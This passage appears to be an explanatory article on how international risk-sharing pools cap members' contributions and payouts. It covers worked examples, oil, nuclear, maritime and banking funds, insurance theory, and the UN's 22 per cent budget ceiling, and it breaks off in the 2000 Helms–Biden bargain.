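# Contribution ceilings and coverage limits in international risk-sharing arrangements

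## How a risk pool works and where its limits sit

International risk-sharing arrangements are agreements under which states, or firms in several countries, pay towards losses that any of them may suffer or cause. They exist for nuclear accidents, oil spills, shipping casualties, bank failures, government debt crises and hurricanes. The members of an arrangement form a risk pool. Some pools collect money in advance, while others consist mainly of a promise to pay when a loss occurs. Nearly all limit what one member can owe, what the pool will pay out, or both.

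In a risk pool, each member pays smaller bills more often instead of a very large bill rarely. The pool does not make the losses themselves less frequent. Suppose five members each have a one in ten chance of losing $200 million in any year, and the losses are independent. A member on its own pays $200 million about once a decade. If the five share every loss equally, each pays $40 million for each loss, and at least one loss occurs in about four years out of ten. Each member's average cost is $20 million a year either way, but a pool member would pay $200 million in one year only if all five had losses that year, a chance of one in 100,000.

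That smoothing lowers premiums. CCRIF SPC (2024), which insures Caribbean and Central American governments against disasters, estimates that its premiums are 35 to 50 per cent lower than members would pay if each bought cover alone on the reinsurance market, where insurers themselves buy insurance.

### Five members and one loss

Real members differ in size, so equal shares are seldom acceptable. The pool needs a contribution base, which is a quantity used to divide the loss, such as national income, reactor capacity or tonnes of oil received. If the five members, A, B, C, D and E, have 50, 20, 15, 10 and 5 of the base's 100 units, a $200 million loss costs $2 million per unit. A owes $100 million, B $40 million, C $30 million, D $20 million and E $10 million. Each contribution equals the loss multiplied by the member's fraction of the base.

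The IOPC Funds, intergovernmental bodies that compensate victims of tanker spills, charge their contributors in proportion to the oil they receive. Contributors are companies and other bodies that each received more than 150,000 tonnes by sea in a year. For the 2024 *Marine Honour* spill, the governing body set a levy of £15 million, payable by March 2026. Contributors had received about 1.44 billion tonnes in the year before the spill, so the levy came to £0.0104126 per tonne, or roughly £104,000 for a company that had received 10 million tonnes. Because the levy is based on the year before the spill, contributors can't reduce their bills by importing less oil afterwards.

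### A ceiling on one member's share

Member A pays half of the total, and may refuse to join on those terms. Suppose the members agree on a share ceiling, under which nobody pays more than 30 per cent of the total. A's bill falls from $100 million to $60 million, and the $40 million difference is the cut-off amount.

Who bears that $40 million depends on whether the agreement has a redistribution rule. If it doesn't, B to E pay what they paid before, and the pool bears the shortfall, collecting $160 million against a loss of $200 million. If it does, the other four members cover the shortfall in proportion to their units. Their bills rise by 40 per cent, to $56 million, $42 million, $28 million and $14 million, and the pool collects the full $200 million. In general, when one member with a fraction *f* of the base reaches a ceiling *s*, redistribution multiplies every other member's bill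 by (1 − *s*)/(1 − *f*), which here is 0.7/0.5, or 1.4.

In 2006 the IOPC Funds' Supplementary Fund, an optional extra layer of compensation, had a 20 per cent ceiling on the contributions from any one country. Japan reported 31.64 per cent of the oil, so contributors elsewhere had to cover 80 per cent of the total instead of 68.36 per cent, an increase of 17 per cent (0.8/0.6836 = 1.17). The Fund's actual surcharge on them was also 17 per cent, or £0.0002931 on a levy of £0.0017223 per tonne.

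The nuclear compensation fund, by contrast, leaves the amount above a state's ceiling uncollected. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage (CSC)*, a guide to the treaty behind the fund, reproduces a ceiling equal to a state's percentage in the UN budget plus 8 percentage points, with no clause charging the difference to anyone else. The treaty measures that percentage against the total before the ceiling applies. In the five-member example, A would therefore pay $60 million of the $160 million collected, so a "30 per cent" ceiling would leave A paying 37.5 per cent of the money that victims receive.

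Redistributing one member's excess can push another member over the ceiling. With a 25 per cent ceiling, A would pay $50 million, and spreading its other $50 million would raise B's share to $60 million. The pool then has to cap B at $50 million as well and divide B's excess $10 million among C, D and E. With five members, the pool cannot raise the whole bill if the ceiling is below 20 per cent. At exactly 20 per cent, everyone pays the same regardless of the contribution base.

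### Ceilings in money, and limits on the payout

Suppose the pool replaces the share ceiling with an amount ceiling, so that no member can owe more than $70 million for one event. For the $200 million loss, A pays $70 million, leaving a cut-off amount of $30 million. A 30 per cent share ceiling reduces A's bill for every loss, however small, whereas the $70 million ceiling has no effect until the loss passes $140 million and then cuts more from A's bill as the loss grows. At $1 billion, the amount ceiling would bind A, B, C and D, and even with full redistribution the five members could raise only $350 million.

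Ceilings on amounts differ in the period they cover. The treaty of the European Stability Mechanism (2026), the euro area's rescue fund for governments, limits each state's total liability over its whole membership to its share of the fund's authorised capital. If one state fails to pay, the fund calls for more capital from all members, but no state's lifetime maximum changes.

A coverage limit, unlike a contribution ceiling, caps what the pool pays out. If the pool pays at most $150 million for one event and valid claims total $200 million, each claimant receives 75 cents on the dollar, a method known as proration. Every member's bill falls by a quarter, so no member gains at another's expense, but the claimants are left $50 million short.

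| $ million, for a loss of 200 | No limit | Share ceiling 30%, cut-off amount lost | Share ceiling 30%, redistributed | Amount ceiling 70, cut-off amount lost | Coverage limit 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (50 units) | 100 | 60 | 60 | 70 | 75 |
| B (20 units) | 40 | 40 | 56 | 40 | 30 |
| C (15 units) | 30 | 30 | 42 | 30 | 22.5 |
| D (10 units) | 20 | 20 | 28 | 20 | 15 |
| E (5 units) | 10 | 10 | 14 | 10 | 7.5 |
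| Collected | 200 | 160 | 200 | 170 | 150 |
| Left unpaid | 0 | 40 | 0 | 30 | 50 |

A share ceiling and a coverage limit together cap the amount a member can owe. In a pool with a 30 per cent share ceiling and a $150 million coverage limit, each member in effect has an amount ceiling of $45 million, even if the treaty does not include one. Without a coverage limit, the share ceiling would not cap the amount, because the total being shared would have no maximum.

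### Layers, calls and backstops

Most pools pay only the part of a loss above a set amount. They divide losses into layers, which are bands with a lower and an upper limit, and assign each layer to one payer. Marine insurance is an unusually clear example. Shipowners insure their liabilities to others through mutual associations called P&I (protection and indemnity) clubs, and the clubs share large claims among themselves. For 2026/27, according to the UK P&I Club (2025), a shipowner's own club pays the first $10 million of a claim, and the clubs jointly pay the next $90 million, which the trade writes as "$90 million excess of $10 million". A reinsurance programme covers the layer from $100 million to $2.35 billion, and a further policy adds $1 billion above that. On a $200 million claim, the shipowner's club therefore pays the first $10 million, the clubs together pay the next $90 million,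 including a share from the shipowner's club, and the reinsurance programme pays the remaining $100 million.

The most a fund can pay depends on whether its limit applies to its own layer of compensation or to all layers combined. The IOPC Funds' *Text of Conventions* (2018) gives a maximum of 203 million SDR for one spill under the main oil fund, but that figure includes whatever the shipowner or its insurer has paid. If they pay 50 million SDR, the fund can contribute at most 153 million.

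Treaties often state such figures in Special Drawing Rights (SDR) so that no member's currency sets the limit. The SDR is a reserve asset that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) created in 1969. The IMF's *Questions and Answers on Special Drawing Rights* explains that it is not a currency. It is worth a fixed basket of dollars, euros, yen, pounds and renminbi, and the IMF publishes its value each working day. The IMF's *SDR Valuation* (2026) put one SDR at $1.36558 on 7 August 2026, which makes the oil fund's limit of 203 million SDR about $277 million. REMPEC's *IOPC Funds*, a summary by a Mediterranean pollution-response centre, gives the limit as $285.6 million, using another day's rate.

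Pools also differ in when they collect contributions. Banks pay into Europe's Single Resolution Fund in advance, for use when one of them fails. The fund's target is at least 1 per cent of the deposits protected by guarantee schemes in the 21 participating states. It held over €81 billion at the end of 2025, and the Single Resolution Board's *Third year SRB will not impose Single Resolution Fund levies* announced that banks would owe nothing for the coming year unless circumstances changed.

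The nuclear fund holds no money until an accident happens. Under the *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage*, as printed by the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office in 2025, the state whose courts have jurisdiction then asks the other states for funds "to the extent and when they are actually required". This kind of demand after a loss is known as a call. The European Stability Mechanism has both paid-in capital and the right to call for more. Its treaty provides for about €82 billion of paid-in capital and about €633 billion that the fund may still call, at seven days' notice in an emergency.

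Paying in advance fixes a member's cost early and removes the risk that other members will default. If the pool instead calls for payment after a loss, members keep their money until then, but each has an open-ended obligation, so pools tend to cap these calls. When a national fund runs short, Article 104 of the EU's bank resolution directive, *Extraordinary ex-post contributions* (2014), limits the extra amount it can raise from banks to three times their annual contributions.

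Some risk pools have a backstop, usually a state or group of states, that pays for losses above the last layer. The Single Resolution Board describes a Common Backstop to its fund, which member states agreed in principle in 2013. In nuclear liability, states fund some of the layers themselves. The University of Oregon's *Protocol To Amend The Convention Supplementary To The Convention On Third Party Liability*, a 2004 text for a group of mainly European countries, provides for up to €1.5 billion in compensation. The operator's insurance covers the first €700 million, the state where the plant stands covers the next €500 million, and all the member states together cover the last €300 million. Without a backstop, the people who suffered the loss bear any amount above the top layer.

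### Who pays, who receives, and who is liable

Limits on contributions and limits on payouts protect different people, though both can appear in a treaty as maximum sums. In the oil funds, the and payers are companies that receive oil and the claimants are fishermen, hoteliers and coastal authorities, so a ceiling that favours one group may leave the other worse off. In a disaster pool, the same government pays the contributions and receives the payouts.

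The two figures do not have to match either. The World Forum of Catastrophe Programmes' *Natural Catastrophes Insurance Cover Individual System Summary Updates* (2026) reports that CCRIF's Caribbean earthquake and cyclone policies for 2024/25 brought in $33.7 million of premium and had coverage limits of $935 million. A CCRIF member owes only its premium. Its policy pays out once the modelled loss passes an agreed lower point, and the payment stops growing at an agreed upper point, which the NDC Partnership's *Caribbean Catastrophe Risk Insurance Facility (CCRIF SPC)* calls the exhaustion point. CCRIF can promise far more than it collects in a year because it holds reserves, buys reinsurance, and is unlikely to face claims from all its members at once.

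In a pool that relies on calls, the ceiling on contributions can set the limit on coverage. Under *VI Rules on Overspill Claims and Overspill Calls and related matters*, from the Norwegian P&I club Gard, the club may call on each member for a limited sum per ship to meet claims that exceed the reinsurance. A shipowner with such a claim can recover no more than the total these limited calls can raise across all the clubs. The Shipowners' Club explains in *The overspill limit* that a mutual policy shows no dollar figure for its maximum because this total changes with the number and size of the ships insured.

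Liability limits on private operators also differ from the limits of a pool, though the two are easily confused. Maritime law lets a shipowner limit its liability for a casualty "to a particular sum", as the UK Supreme Court put it in *MSC Mediterranean Shipping Company SA v Conti 11 Container Schiffahrts-GmbH & Co*, from the National Archives. That rule restricts what victims can recover from one company, whether or not a pool exists. If a firm in C's territory caused the $200 million loss and the law limited its liability to $50 million, the victims would collect $50 million without a pool. A pool whose layer runs from $50 million to $150 million would bring them another $100 million, leaving $50 million of the loss uncompensated.

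The oil fund's limit of 203 million SDR includes the shipowner's payment, so raising the liability limit for shipowners would not give the victims of a very large spill any more money. It would shift part of the cost from oil receivers to shipowners and their insurers. P&I clubs also use liability limits to cap contributions to claims. For any one claim, Gard may call for at most 2.5 per cent of a ship's limit under the 1976 convention on maritime claims, so it could call for no more than $500,000 for a ship with a limit of $20 million.

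### The main arrangements

The UN regular budget shares out a planned expense rather than a loss, but it belongs with these pools because its ceiling on each state's share is a model for dividing bills among states. That ceiling is 22 per cent for 2025–2027, according to the United Nations' *Committee on Contributions*.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Type of limit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN regular budget | Member states | Share ceiling of 22%; 0.01% for the least developed countries | United Nations |
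| Nuclear compensation fund (CSC) | States party to the treaty | Share ceiling of the UN rate plus 8 percentage points, except for the state where the installation is | IAEA |
| Oil-spill funds | Receivers of oil carried by sea | Coverage limits of 203 million and 750 million SDR per spill | IOPC Funds |
| P&I clubs, claims above reinsurance | Shipowners | Amount ceiling per ship and claim; coverage limit equal to the sum of those ceilings | Gard |
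| National bank resolution funds in the EU | Banks | Amount ceiling on calls after a loss, three times annual contributions | *Extraordinary ex-post contributions* |
| Euro-area rescue fund | Euro-area states | Amount ceiling equal to a state's portion of the capital; initial lending limit of €500 billion | European Stability Mechanism |
| Caribbean and Central American disaster pool | Governments and utilities | Coverage limit of up to $200 million per policy | World Forum of Catastrophe Programmes |

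## Why members limit what they pay and what the pool covers

Standard insurance theory gives little support to coverage limits, because they cut off payments for very large losses, when a buyer needs insurance most. In a 1963 paper on medical care, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that under simple conditions a cautious buyer would choose a policy that leaves small losses uninsured and covers large ones in full. Economists have therefore tried to explain upper limits by bankruptcy law and the difficulty of enforcing promises, while political explanations focus on how states bargain.

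### Arrow's case for a deductible

Arrow assumed a risk-averse buyer, one who prefers a guaranteed sum to a gamble with the same average payoff. The insurer bases its premium only on the average payout, usually adding a percentage, called a loading, for costs and profit. Arrow showed that this buyer will choose a policy with a deductible, where the buyer bears a fixed amount of each loss and the insurer covers everything above it.

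Suppose a government has $100 million and each year faces a 10 per cent chance of losing $20 million and a 10 per cent chance of losing $80 million. One policy pays up to $20 million for any loss. Another has a $40 million deductible, so it pays nothing for the smaller loss and $40 million for the larger. Both pay out $4 million a year on average, and the insurer charges $5 million for either. With the capped policy, the government has $95 million left after the small loss and $35 million after the large one. With the deductible, it has $75 million and $55 million. The deductible therefore leaves the government $20 million better off in its worst year, when each dollar matters most.

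Arrow's proof extends this exchange to any policy that pays something for one loss while another loss would leave the buyer poorer. Moving a little of the payout from the first case to the second, without changing the average payout, keeps the premium the same and makes the buyer better off, because an extra dollar is worth more to someone with less. A deductible with full cover above it leaves no such improvement to make, because it guarantees the buyer a minimum level of wealth.

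Arrow also considered an insurer that is itself risk-averse, which is closer to a mutual pool, where the members insure one another. If there are no costs apart from the losses, the two sides should split every additional dollar of loss, which is called coinsurance. Arrow credits this result to the actuarial theorist Karl Borch. The more risk-averse side bears less of each dollar. If a member is nine times as risk-averse as the pool, by economists' usual measure, the pool should bear 90 cents of the next dollar and the member 10. The pool's share never falls to zero, however large the loss, so this result doesn't produce a coverage limit either.

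### Explanations from insurance economics

Martinon, Picard and Raj remark in a paper on health insurance that economists have defended ceilings with much more specific arguments than they use for deductibles. The earliest argument they list, made by Artur Raviv in 1979, combines an insurer's aversion to very large risks with regulatory constraints. In this argument the insurer wants the limit, and an insurer with little capital should want a low limit. The argument applies poorly to a pool of states, which usually has no outside regulator fixing its prices. Without such a constraint, Arrow's second result suggests that a cautious insurer should pay a smaller part of each additional dollar of loss rather than stop paying.

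Limited liability gives buyers a reason to want limited coverage. Huberman, Mayers and Smith (1983), in *Optimal Insurance Policy Indemnity Schedules*, suggest that upper limits result from the protection bankruptcy law gives debtors. Consider a company with $100 million of assets that may face $300 million of claims. Without insurance, it can lose only the $100 million, and the claimants bear the rest. Insurance above $100 million would mainly benefit the claimants, so the company has little reason to pay for it. In a pool of companies, the members with the least capital should therefore ask for the lowest coverage limits, and limits should be close to the loss that would bankrupt a typical member.

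States have no bankruptcy court, but a government that expects foreign aid after a catastrophe has a similar reason to underinsure. The predicted policy also depends on the assumptions. *Optimal Insurance Policy Indemnity Schedules With Policyholders' Limited Liability and Background Risk* (Hofmann, Häfen and Nell, 2019) adds a welfare payment for policyholders ruined by a loss. That payment can make insurance against smaller losses so cheap that buyers should insure them in full. *Optimal insurance design under limited liability* (Bergesio, Koch-Medina and Munari, 2025) finds that the familiar deductible with a cap is best only when both the payout and the part the buyer bears must rise with the loss. If the contract can take any form, the best policy insures some losses fully and leaves others uninsured.

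Cummins and Mahul (2004), in *The Demand for Insurance With an Upper Limit on Coverage*, instead assume that coverage is capped and work out what a buyer should do. The buyer should still choose a deductible with full cover above it, up to the cap. A buyer charged exactly the average payout would want no deductible if there were no cap, but with a cap the buyer keeps some small losses, because the saving on the premium helps when a loss exceeds the cap. For one standard type of buyer, a higher cap leads to a lower deductible. The model is useful for a pool that has to set both the cap and the deductible. But it takes the cap as given, as Doherty, Laux and Muermann point out, so it cannot predict who will ask for a cap or how low it will be.

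One explanation for coverage limits starts with losses that the insurer and the customer can both observe but neither could prove in court. The insurer then pays only to keep the customer's future business, so the most it will pay for one claim is what that business is worth. Promises between states generally cannot be enforced in court either, and economists who study unenforceable agreements have shown how to calculate the limit.

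### Sharing risk when nobody can enforce payment

*Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts* (Thomas and Worrall, 1988) models a firm and a worker who agree on wages but can each walk away without penalty. A contract is self-enforcing if neither has an incentive to break it. *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment* (Kocherlakota, 1993), an early version of a 1996 article, applies the idea to two members who want to share risk. Their incomes vary from period to period but always add up to the same total. Once both incomes are known, the luckier member decides whether to pay the other. If it refuses, neither ever pays again, and each lives on its own income. Kocherlakota proves that this is the worst outcome the members can credibly threaten.

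The lucky member pays only if staying in the pool is worth more than the money. Let *y* be its income, *t* the payment, and *u* the wellbeing it gets from what it spends. Let *S* be the value of its expected future in the pool, *A* the value of its expected future alone, and β the discount factor, the weight it gives to the next period relative to this one. It stays if

*u*(*y* − *t*) + β*S* ≥ *u*(*y*) + β*A*

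Suppose that in each period one member has an income of 150 and the other 50, with an equal chance of either being the lucky one. Wellbeing is the natural logarithm of spending, so each extra unit of money adds less than the one before. Full sharing requires the lucky member to pay 50, leaving both with 100. That costs it ln 150 − ln 100, or 0.405, now. In every later period its average wellbeing is ln 100 in the pool and ½(ln 150 + ln 50) outside it, a difference of 0.144. Adding up this gain over all future periods, with each period weighted by another factor of β, multiplies it by β/(1 − β). The lucky member therefore pays if

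0.144 × β/(1 − β) ≥ 0.405

This holds when β is at least about 0.74. The exact threshold is ln 1.5 ÷ (½ ln 3), or 0.738.

At a discount factor of 0.7, β/(1 − β) is 2.33, and full sharing fails. Smaller payments can still hold, as the same comparison shows for four possible transfers:

| Payment by the lucky member | Income after payment (lucky, unlucky) | Cost now | Value of future sharing | Does the lucky member pay? |
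|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 130, 70 | 0.143 | 0.226 | Yes |
| 41 | 109, 91 | 0.319 | 0.326 | Yes |
| 42 | 108, 92 | 0.3285 | 0.3281 | No |
| 50 | 100, 100 | 0.405 | 0.336 | No |

The largest constant payment that the lucky member will make is 41.95. A treaty that required the ideal transfer of 50 would collapse the first time a payment came due, leaving the unlucky member with 50. A contribution ceiling just under 42, which is also the coverage limit here, would leave that member with almost 92, about 8 units less than the ideal transfer would provide.

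A discount factor of 0.7 would be very low for one year, but serious losses are rare and a period may last several years. Over five years, 0.7 corresponds to about 0.93 a year. Less patient members can sustain much less sharing. At 0.6 the ceiling falls to about 20.7, and at 0.5 or below members cannot sustain even the smallest payment. Ligon, Thomas and Worrall (2002), in *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment*, prove that such a threshold exists generally when the only penalty for leaving is losing future insurance. They also show that members can do better by letting payments depend on the past, so that a member who received help this year owes something next year. This makes no difference in the case above, which has two equally likely outcomes, but it can help when incomes vary in more complicated ways.

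### What makes the ceiling tighter or looser

On this theory, members ask for a ceiling when they are doing well or expect to need the pool less than others do. Ceilings should be tight where members care little about the future or can manage well without the pool. Kocherlakota finds that full sharing is easier to sustain when members are more patient or more risk-averse, or when their incomes become riskier without any rise in the highest possible income.

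The sustainable payment depends heavily on the threat of permanent exclusion, but treaty members might well readmit a state that had once refused to pay, particularly a large one. If a defaulting member in the worked case could return after three periods, the sustainable payment at a discount factor of 0.7 would fall from about 42 to about 22. Ligon and colleagues also include direct penalties for breaking a promise, such as social disgrace in a village, and show that if these are large enough, full sharing becomes possible again.

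Collecting money in advance can also loosen the limit. *Dynamic Risk Sharing with Prepayment* (Karaivanov, 2026) models an insurer that holds part of a member's income in escrow before anyone knows whether the member will be lucky. A member that then refuses to pay forfeits the deposit, which makes leaving less attractive. In the worked case at 0.7, a deposit of just over 10 per period is enough to restore the full transfer of 50. A pool that collects in advance should be able to set higher ceilings than one that relies entirely on calls. Karaivanov also finds that prepayment doesn't help if members can hide their income, since a lucky member can still claim to be unlucky. The equivalent in an international pool would be a member exaggerating its losses.

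The evidence for the theory comes mainly from villages. Ligon and colleagues tested it on household data from three villages in India and found that it predicted spending better than a model of full sharing did. It explained how a household's spending responds to changes in its income, but not how spending differs across households, since wealthier ones spent less than it predicted. *Risk Sharing in Village Economies Revisited* (2015) raises the more serious objection that the standard model tends to predict more insurance than villagers have. One possible reason is that households can leave the village arrangement and share risk with a few neighbours or relatives, which is better than being alone. States can do the same by forming regional or bilateral arrangements, so a ceiling that assumes a departing member will be alone may be too high.

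Reichlin's *Relating Output and Volatility in a Model of International Risk Sharing* applies the same type of model to countries that cannot commit to repaying in full. Such a model is still far from explaining the ceiling in a particular treaty, because states have reputations and other dealings with one another, and some of their reasons for limiting payments have little to do with the temptation to leave.

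### Large members and their share of the cost

The largest members of a pool usually have the most to gain from a share ceiling. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) explains why large states tend to contribute more than their share to a common effort even when no formula charges them more. It treats defence as a public good because once an alliance deters an enemy, every member benefits, including those that paid nothing.

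Olson and Zeckhauser's example has two countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Each buys defence until another unit is worth less to it than the unit costs. Big Atlantis places a higher value on defence and buys more. That amount exceeds what Little Atlantis would buy alone, so Little Atlantis buys none. The alliance also ends up with too little defence. Suppose another unit costs $1 million and is worth $900,000 to Big Atlantis and $500,000 to Little Atlantis. Together they value it at $1.4 million, but neither will buy it. They find that the imbalance in spending is less extreme, but doesn't disappear, once they allow for the other spending each country gives up.

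Olson and Zeckhauser tested the prediction on the 14 NATO members for which they had 1964 data. The United States spent 9.0 per cent of its national product on defence, while Luxembourg, the smallest member, spent 1.7 per cent. Across all 14, the rank correlation between economic size and the percentage spent was 0.49 (1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly). The result was statistically significant, but Portugal, with the second-smallest economy, had the second-highest percentage. Olson and Zeckhauser note that Portugal was also fighting an independence movement in Angola, which had nothing to do with the alliance. They present data from the United Nations as further support. Zeckhauser later pointed to OPEC, the oil producers' group, in which Saudi Arabia, the biggest producer, had to make disproportionately deep production cuts to keep prices up.

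The theory predicts that the largest members will ask for a ceiling before signing, while they can still refuse to join. Olson and Zeckhauser argue that a large state loses its strongest bargaining weapon once it has signed. Its threat to withhold contributions is weak because it values the common effort more than the others do, and even a successful threat would extract only small sums from small members. A ceiling in the treaty protects the large state from that weakness. The ceiling should be tightest when the pool can't work without a large state that could manage on its own.

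However, a share ceiling can create a new imbalance. Olson and Zeckhauser's remedy for underprovision is to divide the cost of each additional unit in proportion to its benefits. In the five-member pool described earlier, member A has half of the contribution base. Suppose A also receives half of the benefits. Under a 30 per cent ceiling, with the excess redistributed to the other members, A pays 30 cents of every extra dollar of cover and receives half its value, while the other four pay 70 cents for the other half. A will want a larger pool than the others do, and if all five must agree on its size, the others can keep it smaller than A wants.

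The main objection to applying this theory to risk pools is that compensation is mostly a private benefit. A payment to one country's fishermen doesn't compensate another country's, and a pool can refuse to cover states that don't contribute. Olson and Zeckhauser themselves observe that private benefits reduce both the shortfall and the imbalance. Their argument fits better where a pool produces something everyone shares, such as public confidence in a dangerous industry or money for preventing accidents.

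### Parliaments and dependence on one payer

Members also set ceilings because a parliament that controls public spending may refuse to approve an obligation whose size depends on accidents in other countries. A finance minister can defend paying at most $70 million more easily than paying half of an unknown sum. In 2012, for example, Germany's constitutional court required assurance that the country's liability to the euro-area rescue fund would not exceed its stated share without parliamentary consent.

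If this account is right, the governments that ask for a ceiling will be those that need a vote to spend money, whatever their size. The ceiling will be an amount rather than a percentage, and about as high as the most reluctant legislature whose support the pool needs will accept. The account is weaker as a general explanation because many treaties limit a member's percentage, which on its own gives parliament no maximum figure. The other members also cannot easily tell a real parliamentary constraint from a bargaining position, because a government gains by claiming that its legislature will accept no more, even when the legislature would.

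Percentage ceilings make more sense as a way to limit a pool's dependence on one member. If one state provides half of the money, it can put the pool at risk of closure by paying late, and the other members may defer to it on matters unrelated to money. Olson and Zeckhauser worried that a high American share, caused partly by other countries' unpaid quotas, was threatening the independence of the United Nations. The United States has used the same argument in seeking a lower share of the UN budget. Small members wary of a dominant payer could ask for a ceiling for the same reason, and both they and the large payer would want it well below half.

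A large payer may want to keep its influence, though. In the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, members that supply more capital have more votes, so a state that values control has a reason to resist a ceiling on its contributions. The dependence argument also holds only if someone else makes up the difference. Otherwise, the pool has less money and still relies heavily on its largest member.

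### Writing a treaty before the losses are known

States often have to agree on limits before anyone knows how large the losses could be. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, treat the features of treaties as deliberate responses to such problems. They assume that states are risk-averse and design institutions to serve their joint interests. They distinguish uncertainty about what other states want and how they will behave from uncertainty about the state of the world, such as how much oil lies under a disputed seabed. They conjecture that states build in more flexibility when the second kind of uncertainty is greater.

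Koremenos and colleagues distinguish two types of flexibility: escape clauses, which let a member respond to a shock without changing the agreement for everyone, and renegotiation or expiry clauses, which reopen the agreement itself. A contribution ceiling is somewhat like an escape clause because it frees a member from part of its obligation when a loss is extreme. Unlike most escape clauses, it does so automatically and at a point known in advance. If their reasoning extends to ceilings, all members should want a low initial ceiling when a risk is new and a procedure for revising it as they learn more. Thompson's *Rational Design in Motion* uses the international climate regime to examine whether uncertainty produces flexibility.

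Koremenos and colleagues measure an enforcement problem by the lowest discount factor that can sustain cooperation. In the worked case for two members, that factor is 0.74 for a payment of 50, 0.7 for a payment just under 42, and about 0.6 for a payment of 20. A treaty with a lower ceiling can therefore hold among less patient members.

Koremenos and colleagues' approach explains little about which member pays less, because they deliberately set bargaining aside and look at the broad features of the result. Two ceilings may protect members equally well against an unknown loss and still divide the cost very differently. They call this a distribution problem and regard it as most severe when one side's gain is the other's loss, as under a redistribution rule. States facing the same uncertainty could therefore agree quickly that the treaty needs a ceiling but argue for years about how high to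 set it.

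## A ceiling on one member's percentage in the UN budget

The United Nations divides its regular budget, which pays for its daily running, among 193 member states. The General Assembly sets each state's percentage for three years at a time in the scale of assessments, after an expert group, the Committee on Contributions, calculates the figures. The percentages must add up to 100, so when the 22 per cent maximum lowers one state's share, other states must pay the difference. The maximum is therefore a share ceiling with redistribution.

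### How the UN calculates each rate

The calculation starts with gross national income, which is everything a country's residents earn at home and abroad. The UN converts it to dollars, usually at market exchange rates, and works out each state's share of the world total twice. For 2025–2027 it used average income over three years (2020–2022) and over six (2017–2022). It runs every later step on both sets of figures, then averages the two results. Using both periods is a compromise between members that wanted recent data and those that wanted stable bills.

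For countries below the World Bank's high-income line, the UN next subtracts 12.5 per cent of total external debt from each year's income, as if the country were repaying all of it over eight years. It then recalculates all the shares. The debt adjustment moves only 0.766 percentage points between members.

The low-income adjustment moves ten times as much, 7.897 points. Its threshold is the world's average income per person, which was $11,897 in the three-year data and $11,473 in the six-year data. A state below the threshold has its share reduced by

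0.8 × (1 − income per person ÷ threshold)

If the threshold were $5,000, a state with an income of $1,000 per person would fall 80 per cent short of it, and its share would drop by 64 per cent. States above the threshold make up the difference in proportion to their own shares. The United States takes on none of it, because its share will be set at the maximum anyway.

The next steps apply two smaller limits, then the 22 per cent maximum. The floor of 0.001 per cent raised the rates of 14 states, and a state at the floor owed $31,509 in 2024. The ceiling of 0.01 per cent for the least developed countries lowered the rates of eight states, and Bangladesh benefited most. The table shows the full calculation for five states, using figures from the United Nations' *Report of the Committee on Contributions* (2024).

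| Per cent of the budget | United States | China | Japan | India | Bangladesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world income | 24.976 | 18.448 | 5.500 | 3.153 | 0.460 |
| After debt adjustment | 25.283 | 18.354 | 5.568 | 3.112 | 0.455 |
| After low-income adjustment | 25.283 | 19.319 | 6.595 | 1.052 | 0.169 |
| After floor | 25.283 | 19.316 | 6.594 | 1.052 | 0.168 |
| After ceiling for least developed countries | 25.283 | 19.374 | 6.614 | 1.055 | 0.010 |
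| After 22 per cent maximum | 22.000 | 20.004 | 6.930 | 1.106 | 0.010 |

The UN General Assembly adopted these final rates on 24 December 2024 in *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024). The nuclear compensation fund uses the same rates in its formula.

### Who pays the points above 22 per cent

The maximum lowers the US rate by 3.283 percentage points. The other states cover the difference in proportion to their shares, except those at the floor or at the ceiling for the least developed countries. This adds 0.630 points to China's rate, 0.316 to Japan's, 0.261 to Germany's, 0.183 to the United Kingdom's and 0.176 to France's. It adds 0.051 points to the rate of India, where income per person is about $2,000.

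IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, puts the 2026 regular budget at $3.45 billion, so one percentage point is about $34.5 million. On that basis, the ceiling saves the United States about $113 million a year and costs China about $22 million, Japan $11 million and Germany $9 million. Actual bills differ a little because the UN also credits members with revenue from a tax on its staff's salaries.

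The American saving is larger than 3.283 points. Without a maximum, the United States would also help pay for the low-income adjustment, as other rich countries do. The Committee's illustration of that adjustment on six-year data, which appears to include the United States among the payers, raises the share of every state above the threshold by 13.6 per cent. That would take the American rate to almost 29 per cent. The three-year data would give a lower figure, since China is above the threshold in those data and would bear part of the cost. A fair estimate of the American rate without a maximum is about 28 per cent.

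Other rich countries pay that extra amount too. The Japanese and British rates are each 26 per cent higher than the country's share of world income. The American rate is 12 per cent lower than the American share.

The ceiling costs other members more when the American economy makes up a larger share of the world total. It shifted 8.467 percentage points of the budget to them in the 2007–2009 scale but only 0.762 in 2016–2018, when the United States would have paid less than 23 per cent even without the ceiling. The amount shifted has grown in each scale since.

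### From 39.89 per cent to 25

The UN has limited the percentage of its budget that any one member pays since its first scale of assessments. In 1946 the Committee on Contributions proposed charging the United States 49.89 per cent, because the war had left it with about half of the income the Committee was measuring. Senator Arthur Vandenberg, a US delegate, objected that no single state should have so much weight in an organisation of equals, and the General Assembly settled on 39.89 per cent.

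The US rate then fell in stages, to 33.33 per cent in 1954 and 31.52 per cent by 1971, as other economies recovered and new members joined. It dropped to 25 per cent in the 1974–1976 scale. Congress had passed legislation in 1952 telling the government to pay no more than a third of the budget, and in 1972 it lowered the limit to a quarter. The entry of East and West Germany in 1973 made the second cut easier for other members, because the two countries' contributions could make up the difference.

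From 1956 to 1976 the UN also had a per-person ceiling: no country could be charged more per person than the United States. This helped small, rich countries. The Assembly voted in 1974 to abolish it.

The scales from 1986 to 1998 had a third kind of limit, which restricted how much a state's rate could change from one scale to the next. The Assembly phased it out because it created distortions of its own, and the Committee still opposes bringing it back.

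### The bargain of December 2000

By the late 1990s the United States owed the UN well over $1 billion by the UN's count. A 1999 US law, known as Helms–Biden after the senators Jesse Helms and Joe Biden, offered $926 million towards the debt in three conditional instalments. To receive the second and largest instalment, $582 million, the UN had to cut the American rate to 22 per cent for the regular budget and 25 per cent for peacekeeping.

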